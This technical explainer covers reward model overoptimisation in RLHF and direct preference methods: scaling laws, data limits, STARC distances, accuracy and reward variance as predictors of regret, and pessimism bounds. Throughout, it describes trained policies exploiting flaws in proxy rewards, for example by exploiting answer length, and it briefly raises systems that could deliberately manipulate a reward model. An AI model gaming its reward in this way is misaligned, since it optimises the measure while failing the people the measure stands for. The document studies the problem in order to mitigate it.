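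Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2.5, or n of about 1,400. At that point it is 1.25 standard deviations above the initial policy. The gain disappears at d = 5, but reaching that distance takes about 200 billion draws per prompt. With best-of-n, overoptimisation therefore usually means losing part of an improvement. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, so it can more easily end up below its starting point.

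Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results accurately. This is good evidence for the formula, although the extrapolation is fairly short because sixty times as many draws increase d only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their laws predict the gold reward better than the gap between the gold reward and the proxy score.

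Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not make the problem worse. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

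The distance d is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher divergence. A policy can change in many ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

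### The KL penalty in practice

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty weights and found that the penalty acted much like stopping an unpenalised run early. A larger weight made training settle closer to the initial policy, which could stop the policy before the gold reward fell. At a given distance from the initial policy, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no measurably higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

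The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also has a built-in constraint that keeps each new policy close to a recent one, which seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than the explicit penalty did. They could not explain why.

If the penalty acts like early stopping, engineers need to know where to stop, and they can't locate the peak without measuring the true reward. Stopping too early also gives up some of that reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the design with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty weight of 0.2, which led to a significantly lower final gold reward than a smaller penalty did. The three-response example had the same trade-off.

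### Equal test loss and equal robustness

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, even if one was small and trained on much data and the other was large and trained on little. They tested this by comparing the test loss of many reward models with the gold score of the best of 1,000 responses, and describe the result as weak evidence for their hypothesis.

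A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons reduced the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693) and did not improve the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

These results count against the view that test error is useless for predicting what happens to a policy. They are still compatible with the theorems, which allow any reward model that has low test error. Gao and colleagues' reward models all shared an architecture, a training method and a source of data. Among such similar models, lower error on familiar responses may well go with lower error on unfamiliar ones. The comparison included nothing like a model constructed to be right about everything except one bad response, which would also have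 an excellent test loss. The optimisation was also fairly mild, with a KL divergence of about 6. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that even ordinary reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model, so it might seem that they would avoid overoptimisation. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the closed form for the penalised optimum, and solves it for the reward:

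R̂(s, a) = λ · log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + λ · log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Engineers can therefore put the first term into the usual preference loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward model, and it is already the optimal policy for that reward once the penalty is included.

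In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of λ. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

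As the KL divergence increased, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With a small λ, which allows a large divergence, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact form.

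The reason these methods overoptimise is less obvious, because training never generates new responses and searches them for high scores. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave the policy underdetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the data contain only two comparisons. One annotator preferred the first response to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives these two responses equal probability. The loss is the same if the policy gives each of them 50% or if it gives each a probability of one in a million and almost everything to the third response, which no annotator has seen.

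A similar result appeared in a small artificial task, where a recurrent neural network was trained on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. Theorem 3.1 avoids this weakness by requiring the training distribution to cover everything.

The policies exploited answer length, among other things, but correcting for length did not remove the hump. Penalising length changed the relationship between win rate and KL divergence, and may even have made overoptimisation worse.

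### How much preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to higher gold scores, but the constants in their formulas did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support.

Their model has a fixed collection of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs that someone chose without knowing the rewards. The reference policy also ignores the rewards, so its average reward is μ. Any policy that uses the data and has an expected KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy then improves on μ by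 at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies.

1. For any t above 0, a standard inequality limits t times the gain to K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under the reference policy. For normal rewards that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
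2. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM independent normal draws, or falls back on μ. The expected gain from that choice is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The bound holds however the policy uses the data, whether the labels are error-free or follow the noisy Bradley–Terry model. If annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, a policy can use the resulting ranking to come within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and M are large, so the bound is loose by at most that factor.

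Because of the logarithm, extra data improves the policy slowly. With p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000. A further tenfold increase, to 3 million, raises it only to 4.7σ. The useful KL divergence also grows slowly. At 300,000 comparisons, increasing the KL budget beyond about 8.7 can't raise the limit any further.

This theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is a posterior mean, which is the expected true reward of each response given all the comparisons. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean would be each proxy score multiplied by 0.8. With such a proxy, any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy can make the true reward level off but can't lower it. Calculating a posterior mean requires the correct prior distribution over rewards,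 and an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons isn't guaranteed to produce one.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They fitted straight lines to these peaks against √log M and three alternatives.

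For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with error-free labels, √log M fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M, so the slow growth is well supported. The square root is less certain, because log M reached 0.990 on the same data and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. Statistical tests could not separate the two in any of the four settings with the smallest proxy. They favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with error-free labels, but with noisy labels at least one setting with the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy was inconclusive. The two are hard to distinguish because log M only roughly doubles over this range of M, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is close to a straight line in log M.

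The formula fitted well even though it assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, and the scores were skewed towards low values for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, because every prompt contributed 300. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the improvement may come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

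These peaks are gains over the reference policy. Converting them to regret would require the best and worst gold rewards that any policy could achieve, which the paper does not report. Reaching a peak also requires stopping at the best n, and finding that n required the gold model. An engineer without a gold model would probably do worse.

### Human judges and rare cases

A gold model is a convenient judge, but engineers want policies that satisfy people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies used synthetic judges, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. Two studies checked the curve with human evaluators.

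The gap also appears when people, rather than a gold reward model, judge the policy's outputs. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies with a range of KL penalties and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the labellers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

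The same paper shows how good average accuracy can hide an error that a policy could exploit. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But when the edit shortened the summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

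The choice of synthetic judge can determine whether overoptimisation appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, ran the same training methods with three sources of preferences. The win rate rose and then fell with human annotators, and also with a varied set of simulated annotators whose labels contained random errors. It did not fall with a single GPT-4 annotator, although this annotator agreed with the human majority more often than the simulated group did. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' labels were perfectly consistent and their gold reward still fell.

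When people compared the trained policies with an older OpenAI model, the policy trained on human preferences won 55% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4's preferences won 50%. The policy trained on the noisy simulated preferences won 43%, slightly less than the 44% it had won before any reward optimisation.

Gold models can also make a proxy look better than it is. The proxy and the gold model are usually both language models with similar training, and Gao and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated. If both score confident but false answers too highly, the gold score will not fall when the policy learns to give them. A gold model also cannot detect a mismatch between its own scores and what people want.

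None of these studies deliberately tests the rare cases on which the theorems depend, such as a harmful request answered in an unusual style. They report averages over ordinary prompts, and a test set of 128 prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one prompt in 10,000. Best-of-n also seldom produces the rarest responses, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. At n = 8,192, a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion samples would still appear less than once in 100,000. The experiments therefore measure how a typical reward model fails under moderate optimisation and barely test the worst case.

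### New policies trained from scratch

Reward models can fail much more severely when a policy starts somewhere the data hardly cover. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in simple environments with a known true reward (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, 2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, collecting comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improved. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from a random start. If the reward model had captured the task, the new policy should have learned it too.

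In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a reward model learned alongside one policy often failed to train new policies well. McKinney and colleagues varied the first policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. Longer training made the first policy better and the new policies worse. They ran the whole procedure ten times for each setting and trained five new policies from each reward model, so the pattern doesn't rest on a few unlucky runs.

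They think the composition of the data is responsible. A policy that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two examples of good running. A new policy begins with random movements, and the reward model was trained on too few of these to guide it towards running. A held-out sample of the same comparisons would contain equally few random movements, so a low test error would not reveal the problem.

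The failure is easier to see in a second environment, a grid of 400 cells divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The first policy rarely left that room, so the data contained little about the outside one. Some reward models scored a few outside cells higher than any inside cell. Some new policies did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models lowered these false peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. The averaging made hardly any difference to the first policy, so anyone who evaluated only that policy would have missed the problem.

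Engineers reuse reward models this way, as Chang and colleagues did for Rufus-Air. But a language model starts from fluent text, which is much closer to the training data than a robot's random movements are to running.

Longer training did not have this effect in a simpler grid of 100 cells. New policies there did about as well as the first policy, however long the first policy had trained, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one by the distance measure of Gleave and colleagues. McKinney and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah's true reward is almost a linear function of the robot's movements. They don't know whether similar failures that others have seen in more complex tasks have the same cause.

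## Which measurements of a reward model predict regret?

Mean absolute error can be small when a reward model leads to a bad policy, but it can also be large when the model leads to a perfect one, as the earlier example of R + 100 showed. In the three-response example, R̂ = 10R + 5 scores the good, ordinary and bad responses 15, 10 and 5. Its test error is about 9.9, but it ranks all policies in the same order as R does.

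### Changes that keep the order of policies

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant, so the order of policies stays the same. A less obvious change with the same property is potential shaping. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. If the reward may also depend on the next state s′, the shaped reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

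The agent now earns extra for moving to a state with a higher potential. Over a whole episode, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The return changes only by the potential of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Engineers can use this to guide a robot towards a door by giving states near the door a higher potential, without changing which policies are better. For a language model that gives a single response, shaping just adds the same number to all the scores for a prompt.

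The third change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose a robot slips half the time when it steps on ice. A reward of 1 for the step has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for slipping and 0 for staying upright, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions order all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

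A wider class of changes preserves only the optimal policies. For example, R̂ could swap the scores of the ordinary and bad responses and still have the same optimal policy as R. The swap does no harm if training reaches the optimum, but it could do harm if training stops earlier.

### Measuring distance between rewards

STARC distances, short for "standardised reward comparison", ignore all three of these changes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of them, each computed in three steps:

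1. Canonicalise: replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between outcomes.
2. Normalise: divide each representative by its size, which removes differences of scale.
3. Compare: measure the distance between the two results.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version that ranges from 0 to 1. They represent each reward by the equivalent reward with the smallest sum of squares, measure its size by the square root of that sum, and define the distance as half the Euclidean distance.

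With one prompt and three responses, the first step only has to subtract the mean, which removes any added constant. The true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 become 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The second step divides this list by its size, √0.5 or about 0.707, to give 0.707, 0 and −0.707. The same steps turn the flawed R̂'s scores of 1, 0.5 and 1.01 into 0.396, −0.816 and 0.420. Half the distance between the two resulting lists is 0.71, about what two unrelated rewards would give. The table compares this R̂ with three others.

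| Scores for good, ordinary, bad | Test error | STARC distance | Regret of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 10, 5 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.5, −1.01 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.5, 0 | 0.051 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 1 |

The second and fourth rows have the same test error, but the STARC distance is five times as large in the fourth. The distance differs because it gives every response equal weight, however rare the response is in D.

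### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance d limits regret from both sides. Suppose that R̂ scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ c₁ · range J · d

where c₁ depends on the environment but not on the rewards. This covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy return, so it applies to unfinished training as well as to optimal policies. For the other side, they prove that there is always some pair of policies, ranked this way by R̂, for which the loss is at least c₂ · range J · d, with c₂ above 0. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors.

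The upper bound has a short derivation in the three-response example. Let x be the list of differences between the probabilities that π₁ and π₂ give each response, and let r and r̂ be the standardised versions of R and R̂.

1. Since R̂ scores π₂ at least as high, the product x·r̂ is at most 0. So x·r is at most x·(r − r̂).
2. The length of x is at most √2 and the length of r − r̂ is 2d, so x·r is at most 2√2·d.
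3. Multiplying by 0.707, the size removed by normalising R, converts this back to true reward. The loss is at most 2d.

In the third row of the table, this allows a regret of up to 0.53, and the actual regret is 0.5. The lower bound explains why the second row has a positive distance even though its optimal policy has no regret. The R̂ in that row gives the ordinary response 0.5 and a mixture of 75% good and 25% bad responses just under 0.5. Moving from the mixture to the ordinary response therefore raises the R̂ score slightly but lowers the true return from 0.75 to 0.5.

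For n responses, the same derivation gives a constant of √(2n). There are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is useless unless the distance is below about 10^−235. A different STARC distance, which normalises by the range of returns and uses the largest difference instead of the sum of squares, has a constant of 2 for any n. But a sample can't reveal the largest difference over all responses, so the problem of rare responses remains.

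### The true reward and the dynamics

A STARC distance compares R̂ with R, so computing it requires R. The distance also depends on the transition rule, because that determines which rewards are equivalent. In the ice example, the two rewards are equivalent only if the robot slips half the time. On dry ground, where it never slips, one reward is 1 for the step and the other is 0. Skalse and Abate prove that only scaling and potential shaping preserve the order of policies under every transition rule.

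The environment's dynamics are a smaller obstacle to computing STARC distances than the need for the true reward R. One way to canonicalise a reward is to subtract a fixed policy's value (its expected future reward) in the current state and add its discounted value in the next state. Researchers can estimate this from sampled transitions without an explicit transition rule. They still need R, so STARC distances are mainly useful for testing reward-learning methods in environments where researchers have chosen R themselves.

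Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC, an earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.78. It ignores scaling and potential shaping but doesn't use the transition rule. A STARC distance that was otherwise the same reached 0.86, and one that used absolute values instead of squares reached 0.87. The choice of norms could make a much larger difference, and one combination lowered the correlation of an EPIC-style distance to 0.05.

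In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates for a reward with a second target, a random reward and the negative of the true reward were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71. These estimates are in the right order but have the wrong values, probably because sampling noise can only add to a sum of squares. Estimates like these can be used to rank reward models, but not to certify that one is safe.

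### Accuracy as a predictor

For language models, the usual measurement is ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs in which R̂ scores the preferred response higher. It needs only preference labels. Scaling R̂ or adding a constant to it changes neither ranking accuracy nor a STARC distance, but only ranking accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test set.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tests how well accuracy predicts the quality of trained policies. The researchers trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, giving 90 pairs. The researchers optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n with n = 1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty.

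They measured the outcome with a normalised drop ratio:

NDR = [J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)] / [J(π_gold) − J(π₀)]

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimised against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. (The paper swaps these two in the sentence below the formula.) If the gold reward starts at 0 and reaches 2 with the gold model and 1.5 with the proxy, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio measures how much of the gain remains, despite its name. A value of 1 means no loss, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the policy got worse. A positive correlation between accuracy and this ratio means that more accurate reward models tend to lead to less regret.

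The ratio compares the policy with one that the same algorithm trained on the gold reward, whereas regret, as Fluri and colleagues define it, compares the policy with the best possible one. The policy trained on the gold reward may be far from that. If the algorithm achieves little with either reward, the ratio can be 1 while the regret is high.

The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy often had quite different ratios. The paper also scores how highly the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked, with 1 meaning it always came first and 0.5 the score if it always came second. This score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

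If proxies differed from the gold model only by independent Gaussian noise, accuracy would be all that engineers needed to know. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, the share of the proxy gain that is real would be

sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

This share is 0.5 for an accuracy of 75%, 0.8 for 85% (as in the earlier noise example), and about 0.9 for 90%. In the experiment, some pairs fell far from this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as n grew, but with another it fell for nearly all proxies, even though the accuracies were similar. Noise alone can't explain this difference, although flipping labels at random might seem to produce little besides noise.

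### Choosing a better test set

More responses per prompt make accuracy somewhat more informative. With two newly sampled responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.635 for best-of-n and 0.642 for PPO. With five, comparing all pairs raised these to 0.656 and 0.671. The best of the other statistics tested reached 0.677 and 0.688. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses to each prompt generally helped more than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. With a fixed number of comparisons and simulated noisy annotators, extra responses per prompt helped with best-of-n but made no significant difference with PPO.

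Which responses the test compares also matters. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the test paired middling responses with poor ones, and the outcome of PPO when it paired very good responses with middling ones. The researchers suggest this is because PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy's outputs come to resemble the responses that the gold model ranks highly. This fits the distribution-shift explanation, since a test is more useful when it covers what the policy will do after training. Sampling the test responses from the starting policy did not consistently help.

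The correlation also depends on how the reward models differ. In a further experiment with best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome much less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for models of different sizes trained on the same data. The figures for PPO are quite uncertain. In an experiment that varied the KL penalty, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, although the same reward models had given 0.61 in the main experiment. It was 0.67 with a moderate penalty and 0.63 with a larger one.

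### An accurate reward model that trains slowly

A policy can end up with high regret even if R̂ ranks every pair of responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, the variance of R̂'s scores over the responses the policy currently gives to a prompt. If the likely responses all have nearly the same score, the scores provide almost no signal for training the policy to prefer one over another.

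Policy gradient changes the policy in proportion to how much the expected score would rise. When each response has its own parameter, that parameter grows at the rate

π(a | s) · [R̂(s, a) − average R̂ under π]

The expected proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of these terms. This sum can't exceed the reward variance, so low variance means slow progress at that moment. Razin and colleagues prove that training doesn't quickly leave this low-variance state. For neural language models too, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer.

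In the three-response example, suppose that R̂ scores the good response 1, the ordinary one 0.99 and the bad one 0. Its accuracy is 100% and its optimal policy has regret 0. But if training starts from D, the average score is 0.99, so the parameter for the good response grows at a rate of 0.001. With R it would grow at 0.045, which is 45 times as fast. An engineer with a fixed training budget might stop while the policy still mostly gives the ordinary response.

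This cause of regret is separate from the change of distribution. R̂ doesn't overrate any response enough to mislead an optimal policy, and more data about rare behaviour wouldn't help. The definition of a safe distribution assumes an optimal policy, so it doesn't cover this failure. Best-of-n avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

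Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, but absolute error often does. The R̂ in this example has a test error of 0.44, because it scores the ordinary response 0.99 instead of 0.5. The standard deviations of R̂ and R under the reference policy differ by at most the root mean square error under that policy. So if R̂ has a small squared error on the policy's responses and R varies a lot over them, R̂ must vary too. If R barely varies over the likely responses, training on the true reward would also be slow.

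Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly a policy trained with it improves. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes improvement arbitrarily slow, and some almost entirely inaccurate one makes it fast by scoring one good response much higher than all the others. The proof assumes a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients.

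### Testing reward variance

To see whether this matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, with the open reward model ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring their variance.

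| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold scores raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. Early in training, a proxy could even do better than the gold model. After one pass through the prompts, the Pearson correlation with the increase in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance, and −0.28 and −0.51 for the two kinds of accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

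These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to move the policy. They acknowledge that including it makes the link with accuracy look worse than it often is. The advantage of high variance also fades with longer training. When policies were trained on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold model, and it sometimes fell. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to whether a policy's changes are improvements, although reward variance predicts how quickly the policy will change.

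A second experiment with four public reward models showed that variance isn't enough to predict regret. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed between starting policies. A model that separates the likely responses of one policy may give nearly equal scores to those of another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

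### Errors that help and errors that harm

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues show that under policy gradient, some of these errors make no difference and others speed up training. Errors on very rare outputs, discussed earlier, are one harmless kind. Another follows from the formula for the growth of each parameter. When a response scores below the policy's current average, its score lowers its probability, so the exact value hardly matters. If R̂ gives a terrible response 0.2 instead of 0 and the average is 0.6, the policy will usually stop producing it anyway. The exception is when the response resembles high-scoring ones so closely that raising their probability also raises its own.

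An error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The parameter for the best response grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the one for the mediocre response at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, nearly 18 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, and then improves very slowly because its reward variance is close to zero. If R̂ scores the mediocre response −1 instead, only the best response scores above average, and the policy learns to give it without first settling on the mediocre one.

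Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof again assumes a separate parameter for each response. If the best and mediocre responses share features, learning the mediocre one may help the policy learn the best one, and the delay may disappear.

The same mechanism makes a moderate overestimate harmful. If a bad response is common and scores above average, the policy may get stuck on it for a long time, whether or not it has the highest score. This can happen even when automatic checks assign the reward. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, giving half the reward for each sometimes led the policy to learn only the easier one, while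 rewarding only complete success let it learn both. But rewarding only complete success fails if the starting policy almost never follows both instructions, because nearly all responses then score zero and the reward variance is close to zero.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to adjust the accuracy measure. Each test example has one preferred response and one or more rejected ones. Ordinary accuracy counts the example as correct if the preferred response has the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below the starting policy's average, since training is unlikely to move the policy toward those responses. For example, if the average is 0.6 and R̂ scores the preferred response 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4, the example is wrong under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy. The measure requires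 sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it.

The experiments used four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. Each was trained three times with each of 13 public reward models, and ArmoRM served as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to a smaller loss. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely produces did not consistently help.

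These correlations are much weaker than the 0.61 that *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports for PPO. The choice of reward models probably explains part of the difference. The ten models in that paper shared the same architecture and training data and differed only in label noise, while the 13 public models varied far more. Accuracy seems to be better at comparing versions of one reward model than at choosing between models from different developers, which is what engineers do when they consult a public leaderboard.

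Another disadvantage of a leaderboard is that its prompts differ from those used in training. Shang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of reward models, and found that it predicted the trained policies' performance much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. They suggest that even the better measures do poorly because rankings contain only coarse information about the true reward and test sets often lack the prompts and responses that matter.

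## What do data coverage and pessimism guarantee?

Accuracy, distance and reward variance help engineers choose between reward models. Other research keeps the reward model fixed and changes how training uses it. Since R̂ is least reliable where the data are thin, training should discount high scores there. This discount can provably turn a small error under the training distribution D into a limit on the trained policy's shortfall, as long as D covers at least one good policy.

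### Covering every policy or only one

The coverage coefficient of a policy is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the ratio between its probabilities and those of D:

C(π) = E over Dπ of (Dπ/D) = 1 + χ²(Dπ ‖ D)

The coefficient is 1 for a policy that reproduces D and large for a policy that concentrates on behaviour that is rare in D. In the three-response example, it is 1.1 for a policy that always gives the ordinary response, 10 for one that always gives the good response, and 1,000 for one that always gives the bad response.

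Write η for the root mean squared error of R̂ under D. The change-of-measure bound limits the average error under a policy to η·√C(π). Putting this into the earlier split of the shortfall gives, for a policy π̂ that maximises the proxy return,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·√C(π*) + η·√C(π̂)

Here π* can be any policy the engineers would like to match, because π̂ has at least as high a proxy return as any of them. They can hope that C(π*) is moderate. But training picks π̂ by its proxy return, so a guarantee made in advance has to allow for the largest coefficient of any candidate policy. Requiring a limit on that coefficient is called all-policy coverage. In the example η is 0.032, so the bound is 0.032 × (√10 + √1000) = 1.1, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. A guarantee under single-policy coverage would depend only on C(π*), which is 10 for the good response.

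### How pessimism removes the stronger condition

Suppose that engineers have an error bar b(s, a) for every response, at least as large as the actual error |R̂ − R|. They train the policy on the low estimate R̂ − b instead of R̂. The same split then gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E over π* of (R − R̂ + b) + E over π̂ of (R̂ − b − R)

The second average can't be positive, because b is at least as large as any overestimate. In the first, R − R̂ is at most b. So

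J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · E over π* of b
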